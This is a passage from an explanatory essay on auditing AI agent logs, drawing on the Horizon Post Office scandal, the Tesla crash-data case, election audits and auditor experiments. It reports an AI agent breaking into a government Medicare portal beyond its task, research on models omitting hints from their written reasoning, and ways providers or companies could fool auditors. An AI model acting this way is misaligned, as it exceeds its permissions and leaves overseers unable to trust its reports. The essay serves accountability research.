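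The logs themselves worked well. The entries from February 2024 were still readable when Cloudflare began to investigate, and fifteen minutes after declaring an incident, it had a list of nine unauthorised certificates. The logs also let it check the certificates for all its other addresses, and it found no other unauthorised ones. Microsoft, whose software trusted Fina, moved to block the certificates the same day, and Fina revoked the remaining three the next morning.

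Cloudflare admits that it should have noticed much earlier. It has far more expertise than most companies, runs some of the public logs, and offers its customers a service that warns them about wrong certificates. "We failed three times", it writes. Its monitoring didn't produce alerts for certificates issued to numerical addresses such as 1.1.1.1. Even with alerts, it had too many names and certificates for its staff to review by hand, and it had not built filters good enough to pick out the few alerts that mattered. Because so many alerts were harmless, it had also left them off for some of its domains.

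Two outsiders reported the certificates through Cloudflare's official channel on 2 and 3 September, but staff misfiled both reports. The security team acted only when it saw a message on a public mailing list, about 30 hours after the first report.

Detection also depended on luck, because Fina could have kept these certificates out of the logs and they would still have worked with many of the programs that use Cloudflare's lookup service. Browsers require authorities to log their certificates, but most of those programs do not. Cloudflare has found no evidence that anyone misused the certificates, but it cannot verify Fina's statement that it destroyed the secret keys.

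This is a single case, and it became known because the monitoring failed. Owners who spot a wrong certificate within an hour have less reason to publish a long account of it. Still, Cloudflare was unusually well placed to notice, because the logs were public, every entry had the same format, and it knew which certificates it had requested. AI transcripts are mostly private and vary in format, and the people an agent harms often can't search them. Services Australia could not have set up an alert for visits to the Medicare portal, because only OpenAI could see the transcripts that recorded them.

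## Whether a log is true when written, and who holds it

A hash chain protects an entry only after software has written it. If a fault in the email agent's software adds "approved by manager" to an email that no manager saw, the chain preserves the false approval. If the software fails to record an email at all, the chain has no gap for an auditor to find.

To find either fault, an auditor needs evidence from outside the log, such as the manager's recollection or the recipient's copy of the email. Whoever holds that evidence can largely decide whether anyone can challenge the log.

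### Shortfalls at the Post Office

From 2000, sub-postmasters, who ran local branches of Britain's Post Office, had to keep their accounts on Horizon, a computer system that Fujitsu operated. Horizon was not an AI system, but its history is an unusually well-documented case of courts trusting records that were wrong from the start.

Every four or five weeks, a sub-postmaster counted the cash and stock in the branch, and Horizon compared the totals with its own figures. If the branch had less cash than Horizon's figures showed, the sub-postmaster had to make up the difference, at once or over time, before the branch could trade in the next period. Horizon had no button for disputing a figure, so a sub-postmaster who disagreed had to telephone a helpline.

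Some of the shortfalls recorded by the Post Office's Horizon system were not real losses. Alan Bates and other sub-postmasters sued the Post Office, and *Judgment (No.6) “Horizon Issues”* (Fraser, 2019) found a material risk that the versions of Horizon used until 2017 had caused such shortfalls. One sub-postmaster, Mr Latif, transferred £2,000 between two terminals in his branch, and the money disappeared from the system. The Post Office replied that this could not have happened if he had followed the right steps, although it had trusted him to train other sub-postmasters. The judge believed Mr Latif. In 2006, a Fujitsu employee had written that one fault "has been around for years and affects a number of sites most weeks".

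Horizon kept a better record than the one the Post Office relied on. Its audit data included every key a sub-postmaster pressed, in a store designed so that software could write each entry only once. But Fujitsu held this data, and charged the Post Office hundreds of pounds for each request above a yearly allowance. When the Post Office challenged a sub-postmaster, it generally used management data from other systems, which was easier to get but less reliable.

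A dispute at the Lepton branch in October 2012 shows how management data and audit data can differ. The management data indicated that the sub-postmaster had reversed a customer's £76.09 telephone bill payment, so the Post Office made him pay that amount. He denied reversing it and brought in a forensic accountant. A Fujitsu engineer eventually checked the audit data, which showed that the sub-postmaster was right. Fraser points out that if the sub-postmaster had paid without disputing the charge, the Post Office would have kept money it had no right to, and nobody would have written the report that exposed the error.

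Fraser mentions gaps and duplicate entries in the audit store, though he also describes the audit data as a complete and accurate record. The data was still the best evidence available, and he could think of no sensible reason for the Post Office not to consult it in a dispute.

Fujitsu's staff could also insert, edit or delete data in branch accounts without the sub-postmaster's knowledge, and a transaction they inserted could look as if the sub-postmaster had made it. Fujitsu's witnesses accepted this only after a former employee, Mr Roll, described it. A hash chain would not have helped much, because an entry that authorised staff add through the system gets a valid hash like any other.

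A log of what those staff did would have been the obvious safeguard, but Fujitsu kept none before 2009. From 2009 until July 2015, its logs recorded only when staff logged on and off, and the experts on both sides considered even the later logs of little use as evidence. The logs showed that staff had used one of the most powerful forms of access 2,175 times between 2009 and 2019, but little about what they did with it.

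### Presuming that the computer is right

A change in English criminal law made these records harder to challenge. A 1984 law required prosecutors who relied on a computer record to show that the computer had been working properly, or that any fault had not affected the record. The UK Government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains that Parliament repealed this rule on the advice of the Law Commission. From 2000, the year Horizon was introduced, courts presumed that a computer had worked correctly unless someone produced evidence to the contrary.

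To shift the burden back to the prosecution, a defendant had to show that the software might have been faulty, but sub-postmasters had little access to the evidence they needed. They could see their own transaction logs for only 42 days, later extended to 60. They could print the logs on till rolls, but the roll for a single busy day was so long that one Post Office witness used the size of the courtroom to convey its length. Fraser found that sub-postmasters could not have investigated the faults recorded in Fujitsu's internal records using the information Horizon gave them.

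A public inquiry led by Sir Wyn Williams published the first part of its report in July 2025. It found that about 1,000 people had been prosecuted, all but 50 to 60 were convicted, and some 236 went to prison, according to City AM's *Post Office and Fujitsu chiefs ‘maintained fiction’ on faulty Horizon system*. Fujitsu employees knew that Horizon had bugs, and Post Office officials should have known. The Justice Gap's *1,500 Post Office victims await compensation from ‘re-traumatising’ redress system* (2026) reports that the Ministry of Justice has quashed 611 convictions under a 2024 Act, and that victims had received about £1.44 billion by the end of January 2026. Fujitsu had admitted a moral obligation to contribute but had not yet paid anything.

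Reversing the presumption is difficult because so many prosecutions now involve digital evidence. The UK Government suggests stricter rules for evidence that software generates, including AI, but not for material that a device merely captures, such as text messages, photographs and breathalyser readings. An AI agent's transcript would contain both kinds, since the text of an email the agent sent looks like captured material, while its summary of why it sent the email is generated.

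### The crash data in Benavides v. Tesla

Horizon's false records reached the courts easily. In Benavides v. Tesla, an accurate record almost didn't.

On 25 April 2019, a Tesla Model S with its Autopilot driver-assistance system switched on hit a parked vehicle in Florida. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Electrek (2025), citing the trial transcript, reports that within about three minutes the car packed its video and sensor data into one file, uploaded it to Tesla and deleted its own copy. The Spokesman-Review reports that this file, the "collision snapshot", showed what the cameras had detected before the crash, including Benavides.

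Tesla told the family's lawyers that it did not have the snapshot. *Tesla denied having fatal crash data until a hacker found it* recounts that police had taken the car's computer to a Tesla technician, but by then the local copy seemed unrecoverable. The lawyers went to a hacker known as greentheonly, who recovers data from damaged Teslas. FlowingData's *Hacker accesses crash data against Tesla in $243m ruling* quotes the Washington Post's account of his work. Within minutes of plugging in a flash drive with a copy of the computer's contents, he found important data marked for deletion and confirmation that Tesla had received the snapshot moments after the crash. Computers often mark a deleted file's space as free without erasing it, so the data can survive until something overwrites it.

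The Washington Post reported that someone at Tesla had probably deleted the copy on the company's servers too. Electrek called Tesla's conduct deception. Tesla said that it had made a mistake and had not thought the data was there, according to Michigan Public (2025). The recovered files prove that Tesla received the snapshot, but they aren't enough to establish what its employees believed years later. An honest mistake would have affected the family in much the same way as deliberate deception.

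In August 2025, the jury held the driver two-thirds responsible and Tesla one-third, because Tesla had sold a car with a defect that was a legal cause of the harm. *Tesla loses Autopilot wrongful death case in $329 million verdict* reports $129 million in compensatory damages and $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla's share was $243 million, made up of a third of the compensatory damages ($43 million) and all of the punitive damages. Tesla called the verdict wrong. The finding of responsibility concerned the car and was not a ruling that Tesla hid evidence.

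The family recovered the data because a second copy existed outside Tesla's control. Philip Koopman, a specialist in the safety of automated cars, says in Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla's Liability in Crash Case* (2025) that a small memory card behind the dashboard can hold data from as far back as the day the owner bought the car. He advises making sure nobody touches the computer after a serious crash and keeping a chain of custody, a record of everyone who has handled the evidence.

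An AI agent usually runs on servers that belong to the developer or a cloud company, so it leaves no wreckage to search. Even the company that deploys it may lack the necessary evidence. Jankov and Piernot (2026) observe in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* that European law often requires one organisation to explain a decision when others hold the records. A lender might log what it sent to an AI service and what came back, but have no record of the model version, the documents the service retrieved or the threshold that led to a refusal.

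### What a model writes about its own reasons

Investigators particularly want the reasoning a model writes before it acts, but this is a record the system makes about itself. Although a tool call leaves traces elsewhere, such as on a mail server, there is no second record of why the model made the call.

Researchers get around this by giving the model a reason themselves. They ask it a multiple-choice question, then ask again with a hint that favours a different answer, such as a claim that a Stanford professor would choose option C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably influenced it, so the researchers check whether its reasoning mentions the hint.

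*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports 10,506 cases in which a hint influenced an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download:

| Where the model acknowledged the hint | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Reasoning and answer | 32.4% |
| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

Someone who read only the answers would have missed the hint in about 67% of cases, compared with about 12% for someone who read the reasoning. This is a good argument for logging the reasoning, which Bindschaedler and colleagues leave out of their flight recorder, and against treating a model's final explanation as evidence of why it acted.

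The 12% figure may be too low because it depends on finding words in the reasoning that refer to the hint, and *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) warns that a model may mention a hint only while checking an answer it has already reached. *Lie to Me* (2026) found that the rate of omission also differs a lot between model families, and that in every family tested, models were less open about hints that applied social pressure than about hints that involved breaking rules. An investigator therefore can't apply one error rate to every transcript. These results also come from tests with planted hints, and omissions may be more or less common in an agent's ordinary work.

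*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint, which seems right in some cases. *Thought Branches* (2025) describes how a hint might slightly bias many steps, or change how the model frames the question at the start. The written steps could then be the ones that led to the answer, and the account would be incomplete but not false. An investigator who wants to prevent a recurrence would still need to know about the hint.

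*Thought Branches* suggests rerunning the model many times from different points in its reasoning to see where the distribution of answers shifts. This gives investigators evidence that does not depend on the model's own account. But they need access to the same version of the model, which may be available only to the developer.

### Remedies and what they leave to trust

A company can have a separate program record the agent's actions, as Aegis does when it checks each tool call. The agent then can't keep an email out of the log by leaving it out of its own summary. Outsiders still have to trust that every action passes through the recorder, and that the company, which usually runs both programs, has not given its staff a way around it, like the access Fujitsu's staff had to Horizon.

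Trusted hardware can reduce the need to trust the company's staff. It is a chip with a secret key that even the machine's owner should not be able to read. When software creates a record, the chip signs it together with a hash of the software, so an outsider can confirm which program produced the record and that nobody changed it afterwards. If each Horizon terminal had signed its keystrokes this way, a transaction that Fujitsu inserted remotely would have lacked the branch's signature.

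But the chip would also have signed the results of Horizon's bugs, because the approved software was running exactly as written. A camera with such a chip will likewise sign a photograph of a staged scene. A counter inside the chip can number the records, which reveals later deletions but not events that never reached the chip. Users must also trust the manufacturer, and researchers have extracted secret keys from some commercial chips.

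The most direct way to test whether a log is true is to compare it with another party's records. The comparison can also give a rough estimate of how many events are missing from both. Suppose an agent's log shows 900 outgoing connections in a day, a network provider's log shows 800, and 720 appear in both. The agent's log contains 90% of the connections the provider recorded. If it also contains 90% of all connections, there were about 1,000 in total. The two logs together show 980, so about 20 are missing from both. This estimate assumes that the logs miss connections independently. If both tend to miss the same kind of connection, the number missing from both is higher.

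The Post Office already matched Horizon's figures against those of clients such as banks and the National Lottery, and issued more than 100,000 corrections a year to branch accounts. But its own staff decided what a mismatch meant. Among disputed corrections involving the bank Santander, 23% were wrong, according to Fraser. Matching could not have settled Latif's case, because no outside company had a record of £2,000 moving between two terminals in the same branch. Similarly, matching can check an AI agent's emails and purchases, but not steps that stay inside the developer's systems.

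Legal duties to preserve and disclose records can reach those internal steps, but they depend on someone being able to tell when a company has not complied. Fujitsu disclosed about 5,000 reports of known errors in September 2019, months after the Horizon trial had ended. In the Tesla case, showing that the company had once held the snapshot required a forensic copy of the car computer's contents. A company can't plausibly deny that a log existed if an outsider already holds a hash and a count of the entries. However, a court still has to trust the company's search for any records that nobody else knows about.

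Probable Futures, a group of academics, argues that prosecutors and software developers should have to prove that a system is reliable. The president of the Law Society, which represents solicitors, told Computer Weekly that a system's technical standards and performance should be regularly reviewed and disclosed. Such requirements would have helped the sub-postmasters, because the Post Office wanted to use Horizon's records against them, but not the Benavides family, because Tesla was not relying on the snapshot. In cases like the Benavides family's, a court needs to be able to assume that missing data was unfavourable to the company that should have kept it. However, a company that fears this rule may keep everything, including personal data it ought to delete.

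### The case against giving everyone access

When more parties hold copies of a log, it is harder to suppress, but there are also more copies that could be stolen. If each holder has an independent 2% chance of a breach in a given year, the chance that the data is exposed that year is 2% with one holder and nearly 10% with five.

A log's contents can be very sensitive. The email agent's transcripts contain customers' messages and might contain passwords the agent used. A complete transcript of the Medicare breach could include the non-public data the agent retrieved and a working method for retrieving it again. The Tesla snapshot showed a young woman just before she died, and her family could reasonably want the court to see it but not want it published.

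These are strong reasons not to publish logs, but they do little to justify refusing a person the records of their own case. A sub-postmaster accused of theft needed the audit data for one branch, and disclosing it would have revealed little that the branch had not already handled. The Post Office objected in court mainly to the cost and effort, but Fraser thought neither Fujitsu's charges nor the difficulty of reading the data excused the failure to consult it.

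An independent custodian could hold encrypted copies and release only the entries relevant to a dispute. The parties would then have to trust the custodian's security and competence, and even a public body with no stake in the outcome may not be a safe choice. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* describes a software bug at the courts service for England and Wales that lost, overwrote or hid evidence, and reports that the service covered up the bug.

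## Checking a random sample

An auditor with full access to a company's records can rarely check whether every entry is true. To confirm a single approval, the auditor may have to interview the manager and get records from outside the company. Nobody can do this for ten million emails, but one person could do it for 300 in a few weeks. If the auditor picks those 300 at random, the results are good evidence about the rest.

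Suppose an audit team has 100 hours to review 6,000 transcripts, 60 of which contain a violation. It can skim every transcript for a minute each, or examine a random 300 for 20 minutes each. The random sample will contain about three violations. If skimming catches one violation in ten, the team will find about six that way, so careful checking doesn't always find more. But a false approval looks like a real one in the transcript, so skimming won't catch it.

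Careful checking also gives a better estimate of how many violations the log contains. If the team finds three violations in 300 random transcripts and its checks are reliable, its best estimate of the violation rate for the whole log is 1%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.2% to 2.9%. A team that finds six violations by skimming can't make a similar estimate because it doesn't know how many it missed.

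### How many records to check

Let p be the share of records that contain a violation, and n the number of records the auditor draws at random. Each draw has a probability of 1 − p of being clean, so the probability that all n are clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one violation is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 1% of records contain a violation, 299 random records give a 95% chance of finding one, since 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 5%. The formula doesn't include the size of the log, so 299 records work as well for a log of ten million as for one of 100,000. The violation rate matters much more:

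| Share of records with a violation | Records to check for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

A clean sample is weaker evidence than it may seem. If 50,000 of ten million records contain violations (0.5%), an auditor who checks 299 records at random has a 22% chance of finding no violations.

Sampling works badly for rare violations. In the earlier example, where a company's agents perform a million actions a day and ten are harmful, the formula gives a sample of about 300,000. The auditor can reduce this somewhat by never drawing the same record twice. An auditor who checks a fraction f of the log misses any given harmful action with probability 1 − f, and misses all ten with a probability of about (1 − f)¹⁰. This falls to 5% when f is 25.9%, so the auditor has to check about 259,000 actions. At a minute each, one person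 would need about 540 working days to check a single day's log.

Random sampling would almost certainly have missed the Medicare breach. If an auditor had drawn a million runs at random from a billion, any particular run would have had a one in a thousand chance of being included. OpenAI found the breach by searching. A sensible auditor would check every record of the riskiest kinds, such as visits to government websites, and sample the rest.

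### Who draws the sample

The formula assumes that every record has the same chance of selection. If a company chooses which records an auditor sees, it can pick clean ones, and even a large sample then proves very little. Knowing the auditor's selection in advance helps the company almost as much, because staff can correct those records before the auditor arrives.

The company should seal its records before anyone draws the sample. In *ReplayAudit* (2026), a design for auditing companies that train language models for clients, the company records its work as it goes and seals the records before a random draw determines which training steps the auditor will recompute. The full design takes its random numbers from a public beacon, a service that regularly publishes new ones. The version tested so far generates them locally after the seal, so outsiders have less assurance that nobody rigged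 the draw.

Lindeman and Stark (2012) describe a simpler method that election officials use. The officials roll dice to produce a starting number, called a seed, and a published formula turns the seed into a long list of random-looking numbers. Anyone with the seed can recalculate the list. When Merced County in California audited an election in 2011, the four people present each contributed two digits to the seed, so one honest participant was enough to make the result unpredictable.

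An auditor also needs to know how many records exist. Election officials prepare a manifest, which lists every batch of ballots and the number in each. If a box is missing from the manifest, the sample can't include its ballots. Similarly, a company could leave its most embarrassing runs out of the list it gives an auditor. Sealing the list would only preserve the omission, so the auditor should compare the total with an outside count, such as the number of runs a cloud provider billed the company for.

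### When the threat of an audit deters

Random audits can also prevent violations that they would never find, because a company doesn't know which of its records an auditor will check. Let q be the probability that an audit exposes a violation, F the penalty and G what the company gains by breaking the rule. A company that cares only about its average profit will comply if:

q × F > G

Suppose a company could save $2 million a year by no longer having managers approve its AI agent's emails. A regulator audits one company in ten each year, always detects missing approvals, and fines violators $30 million. The expected fine is 0.1 × $30 million = $3 million, so the company does better to keep the approvals. If audits detect only half of violations, the chance of being caught falls to 5% and the expected fine to $1.5 million, which is less than the company would save by dropping the approvals.

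A cap on penalties can have the same effect. If the law limits the fine to $15 million, the regulator has to audit more than 13% of companies each year to deter this violation, even with perfect detection. If the company would gain $20 million, the regulator cannot deter it even by auditing every company. A small company's assets also limit the fine it can pay. An employee may not face the fine at all, and can collect a bonus for cutting costs and leave before the audit.

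A fine can give a company a reason to test and restrict its AI agents, but it can't deter the agents directly. Deterrence also assumes that somebody weighed the gain against the risk beforehand. When an agent meant to research medical spending breaks into a government website, its developer may not have foreseen it. Deterrence is therefore more promising against deliberate shortcuts, such as removing approvals or running a cheaper model than the customer paid for.

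### Audits of Indonesian village roads

In *Monitoring Corruption*, the economist Olken (2007) tested whether the threat of an audit reduces corruption in a place where the auditors might take bribes. He studied 608 villages in Java that were about to build roads with government money, typically around $8,800 per village. A village normally had about a 4% chance of an audit. Olken randomly chose some subdistricts in which every village learned, before construction began, that the government's audit agency would certainly audit its project. The auditors would read their findings aloud at a public meeting in the village.

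To measure the theft independently of the auditors, Olken sent engineers to dig ten holes at random points in each road and estimate how much sand, rock and gravel it contained. Other members of the team surveyed local prices and asked workers what the project had paid them. He then compared the estimated cost of each road with what the village claimed to have spent. Because some material always disappears during construction, he also built four short test roads to measure normal losses.

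In villages with the usual chance of an audit, 27.7% of the reported spending on roads was missing, compared with 19.2% in villages certain to be audited. Olken's estimates of the reduction ranged from about five to nine percentage points, and the smallest wasn't statistically significant. The reduction was about the same whether the auditors visited during construction or only after Olken's engineers had finished measuring, which suggests that the threat of an audit caused the reduction. The audits seem to have been worth the money, since each cost about $335 and reduced theft by about $468.

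Still, nearly a fifth of the money went missing in villages that knew the auditors were coming. The auditors found problems in 90% of these villages, but most were procedural, such as missing receipts, and prosecutions were rare. So even though an audit was certain, the probability of punishment in the formula was much lower than 100%. The audits had the largest effect where the village head faced an election within two years. Olken estimates that only about 6% of spending was missing in those audited villages. This is evidence that audits work better when a forum can impose consequences.

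Some officials may also have switched to a kind of favouritism that the auditors didn't check. Relatives of the project's head were about 14 percentage points more likely to get paid work on the road in audited villages than in the others. Olken acknowledges that officials might have hired relatives because they trusted them to work hard, but he finds some evidence against this. An AI company that knows auditors look only at emails might likewise take more care over emails and less over everything else.

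The experiment compared a 4% chance of an audit with a 100% chance, so it cannot show how well a 10% or 20% chance would work. Olken suggests that a 25% or 50% chance might achieve most of the benefit at a lower cost, but he didn't test either.

### Why a few paper ballots can confirm a machine count

Olken's engineers could expose false receipts because the road was separate evidence that village officials couldn't change by editing a ledger. Paper ballots play a similar role in elections. Rivest and Wack (2006) call a voting system software-independent if an undetected fault in its software cannot cause an undetectable error in the outcome. When voters mark paper ballots and a scanner counts them, election officials can catch a faulty scanner by counting the paper by hand. With a paperless touchscreen machine, they can only recheck records produced by the same software.

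Rivest's later paper, *On the notion of 'software independence' in voting systems* (2008), sums up the approach as "Verify the election results, not the voting system". He considers it effectively impossible to prove that complex voting software has no errors. A hand count makes such a proof unnecessary, so the chain of checkers doesn't have to include the people who wrote, tested and certified the software.

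Officials rarely need to count every paper ballot to check an election result. In a risk-limiting audit, they draw ballots at random and stop once they have strong evidence that the reported winner won. If they never get that evidence, they count every ballot. The risk limit is the largest chance that the audit will stop before a full count when the reported outcome is wrong.

Lindeman and Stark give the example of an election with 10,000 ballots, in which the winner has 4,000 votes and the runner-up 3,500. At a risk limit of 10%, the officials can stop after 96 ballots if the machine read all of them correctly. Moving one vote from the runner-up to the winner changes the gap by two, so the machine must have misread at least 250 ballots, or 2.5%, to produce a false lead of 500. The chance that 96 random ballots include none of these is 0.975⁹⁶, or about 9%, which is under the 10% limit.

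This method requires a record of how the machine read each ballot. Without one, officials can only check whether the sample as a whole favours the winner, which takes many more ballots. If a candidate wins by 55% to 45%, Lindeman and Stark's rules require about 480 ballots on average without individual records, but only 48 with them if there are no errors. *Sublinear Risk-Limiting Audits from Direct Ballot Selection and Statistical Ballot Manifests* (2026) explains that the gap widens in close elections, since halving the margin roughly doubles the sample with individual records and quadruples it without them. Detailed logs can therefore let auditors check far fewer cases, provided they have something to compare the logs with.

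The paper ballots also have to be reliable. Lindeman and Stark warn that an audit may be "mere theater" if officials can't show that nobody added, removed or altered ballots. In a less obvious example from Rivest, a polling station uses an electronic list to record who voted and keeps no paper copy. Officials then have to trust the list's software for the number of ballots there should be.

For an AI agent, the closest equivalent to paper is another party's record of the same event, such as a bank's record of a payment or the access logs of a government website. An auditor could draw 300 entries from the agent's log and compare each with the other party's record. The auditor would also have to draw entries from the other party's records and look for each one in the agent's log, to find actions that the log omits.

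Such a sample could not provide the same kind of assurance as an election audit. An election audit can safely ignore errors too rare to change the outcome, such as a few misread ballots, but a single leaked email can do serious harm. Outside records also don't cover the model's own computations.

### Running the model again

An auditor can check some of those computations by running the stated model on a sample of the logged inputs and comparing the results with the logged outputs. This could expose a provider that charges for one model but secretly runs a cheaper one, or a company that edits its agent's words in the log.

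Checking a random sample can also reveal honest mistakes. In 2025, Anthropic disclosed a bug that had sometimes made its model put Thai or Chinese characters into replies to English prompts and had gone unnoticed for weeks (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025, *DiFR*).

Even an honest provider may get different outputs from identical inputs. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, usually picking at random among the likely candidates. An auditor can reproduce these random choices by using the same seed as the provider.

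Rounding is harder to reproduce. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds 100 and 0.4 first, it rounds the result to 100, then adds the other 0.4 and rounds to 100 again. If it adds 0.4 and 0.4 first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. AI chips round similarly, though with different precision, and the order of their additions can depend on the type of chip and on how many other users' requests they are processing. A tiny difference can change one token, and the rest of the text may then diverge. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test in which a model received the same input 1,000 times, with random choice switched off, and produced 80 different outputs.

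Karvonen and colleagues deal with this by tolerating small differences. Their method feeds the logged output back into the model and checks, at each position, whether the model would have picked the same token with the same seed. If not, it measures how close the choice was. Over 98% of tokens match when the provider is honest. After 300 tokens of output, the method almost perfectly detected models compressed to 4 bits per parameter, a common way to save money. Subtler changes took thousands of tokens to detect, and some were still hard to detect when the auditor and the provider used different chips.

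This costs the provider nothing extra if it already lets customers set the seed. The auditor pays for computing, but at a few dollars per million tokens, checking 10,000 tokens costs a few cents. A more serious limitation is that the method often has to combine evidence from many outputs, so it can show that a provider generally runs the right model but could miss one altered transcript among hundreds. The auditor also needs a copy of the model's parameters, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep secret for their leading models.

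In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) argues that tolerating small differences leaves room to cheat, for example by hiding messages in the choice of tokens. Cankaya shows that an auditor can reproduce some runs exactly, even on a different model of NVIDIA chip, if the provider logs the right details of how it ran them. This does not slow the provider down. Without those details, an auditor may be unable to reproduce the rounding.

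Providers can also make their systems more predictable. *CoRun* (2026) describes software that pads requests so that other users' requests don't affect the result. In a test of three models with 32 prompts each, every output was identical whether a prompt ran alone or alongside 31 others. The test was limited to outputs of at most eight tokens.

If the model is secret, the provider can give the auditor a cryptographic proof that it ran the model correctly, without revealing the parameters. Proving every answer would be far too slow. Karvonen and colleagues report an estimate of about 18 days to prove a single 2,000-token answer from a fairly small model using one earlier method. In *IMMACULATE*, Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026) propose that an auditor pose as an ordinary customer and demand proofs for only a small random sample of requests. They report that this reduces the provider's capacity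 by only about 1%.

Guo and colleagues suppose that a provider cheats on 10% of requests and that a check has a 1% chance of detecting cheating when it occurs. Each audited request then has a 0.1% chance of exposing the provider, so auditing about 3,000 requests gives a 95% chance of catching it, as in the table above. Guo and colleagues argue that a provider has to cheat often to save much money. That is reasonable for a provider trying to cut costs, but a company that wants to conceal one harmful action only has to cheat once.

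The provider must also be unable to recognise the auditor's requests. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) describes a way to identify a model without access to its parameters, by comparing a few hundred tokens of its output with answers from a trusted copy. The paper warns that a provider might recognise published test questions and send only those to the genuine model.

A perfect match shows that the stated model would produce the logged output from the logged input, but not that this run took place at the time recorded in the log. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), another system for proving what a secret model computed, makes the same distinction, since its proofs show only that the provider possesses a valid record of the computation. A company could delete an embarrassing run, give the model a harmless prompt and log the result, and the replacement would pass the check. The auditor could detect the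 substitution if the company had already sealed the original entry.

The email agent's input also includes material from outside the model, such as customer records and a manager's approval. An auditor who reruns the model has to take this material from the log. If a fault in the company's software had inserted a false approval before the agent wrote its email, the rerun would use the same false approval and produce the same email, so the auditor would find no discrepancy.

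## Independent auditors and who inspects them

A company's own staff know its systems and could check its logs. But the company decides their pay and promotion, so outsiders have little reason to believe them when they report no problems. The usual remedy is an outside auditor.

In September 2026 California passed two laws on AI auditors. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote one of them, said that "we cannot expect industry to simply grade its own homework", according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. Outside auditors usually see less than staff. Diakopoulos points out that they can audit a system before its release only if the company invites them or the law requires it. Even then, they may see only a model's inputs and outputs, not its parameters or training data.

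An outside auditor may also depend on the company. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) observe that in markets from accounting to food safety, the company under audit chooses the auditor, pays it and receives its report. An auditor who wants more work therefore has a reason to be lenient. The paper cites a study by Strobl and Xia of two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. Their ratings of the same company differed more when the agency paid by companies plausibly had more business at stake.

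The threat of punishment may not be enough to keep an auditor honest. Suppose an auditor makes a profit of $200,000 a year from a client, expects to keep the client for five years, and would lose it by writing an unfavourable report. Writing that report would cost the auditor $1 million. If a false report has a 5% chance of exposure, the penalty for lying would have to exceed $20 million to make honesty more profitable.

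### An experiment with polluting factories

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in India, ordered plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hires its own auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the waste water and chimney gases, and reports to the state's pollution regulator. Auditors must renew their certificates every two years, and the regulator can strike off any who file false reports. No firm may audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

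The regulator barely reviewed the audit reports because it thought they were inaccurate. Industry then went to court to end the audits, arguing that the regulator didn't follow them up. Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, but Duflo and colleagues estimate that a proper one cost roughly 40,000 rupees at a textile plant, the most common kind in their sample. Some auditors evidently hadn't taken all the measurements.

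Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system at 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose about half of the plants to use it in 2009 and 2010, while the others kept hiring their own auditors. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central pool of money paid every auditor a flat 45,000 rupees ($900), enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
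- Engineering colleges back-checked a random 20% of the auditors' readings. A back-check is a second, independent measurement of something an auditor has already reported. The colleges arrived unannounced, typically ten days after the auditor, and measured the same pollutants in the same places.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings best matched the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter earned 40,000 and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000. The average stayed at 45,000.

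The colleges were sensible checkers because their certificates covered a different class of plant, so they would never compete for these plants' business. Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also measured pollution at a sample of plants under the old system, without warning the auditors.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles, but the back-checks found that 59% did. About 73% of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with only 19% of the back-check readings. If plants had been aiming for that range to save money, the back-checks should have found the same cluster. Duflo and colleagues conclude that auditors made up readings that would show compliance without attracting attention.

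Other pollutants followed the same pattern. For every 1,000 readings at plants under the old system, auditors reported about 845 within the legal limits, while the back-checks found about 557. The new system cut this excess of about 288 by roughly 80%, to about 54.

In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both systems at once. Firms working under both reported more pollution at plants where someone other than the plant had hired them, so the new system did more than attract honest firms. This counts against a theory, which Duflo and colleagues attribute to Bazerman and others, that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial once they are involved in a client's affairs. The evidence is less conclusive when the comparison covers only these firms and subtracts the back-check reading from each auditor's reading, because the sample is small and the difference isn't statistically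 significant.

Plants under the new system also polluted less. When the researchers measured emissions again about six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at plants under the old system. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the fall in air pollution was too small to be statistically significant. The estimate also depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants under the old system. Capping the top 1% of readings shrinks it to 0.11 standard deviations, though the researchers give good reasons to think the extreme readings were genuine.

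The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions, so the share of readings within the legal limits barely rose. This is consistent with the regulator's practice of reserving its harshest penalties for plants far over the limit. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off water or electricity to about 10% of the plants that submitted audits. The auditors' reports therefore went to a regulator with real power over the plants, whereas prosecutions were rare in Olken's village road experiment.

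In both groups, around 30% of plants still submitted no audit in a given year, often because they claimed the rules didn't apply to them, and honest auditors can't report on plants they aren't allowed to inspect.

### Why no single part gets the credit

The experiment shows that the four parts worked in combination, but not which of them mattered. Every plant in the new system got all four, and the sample was too small to test each one separately.

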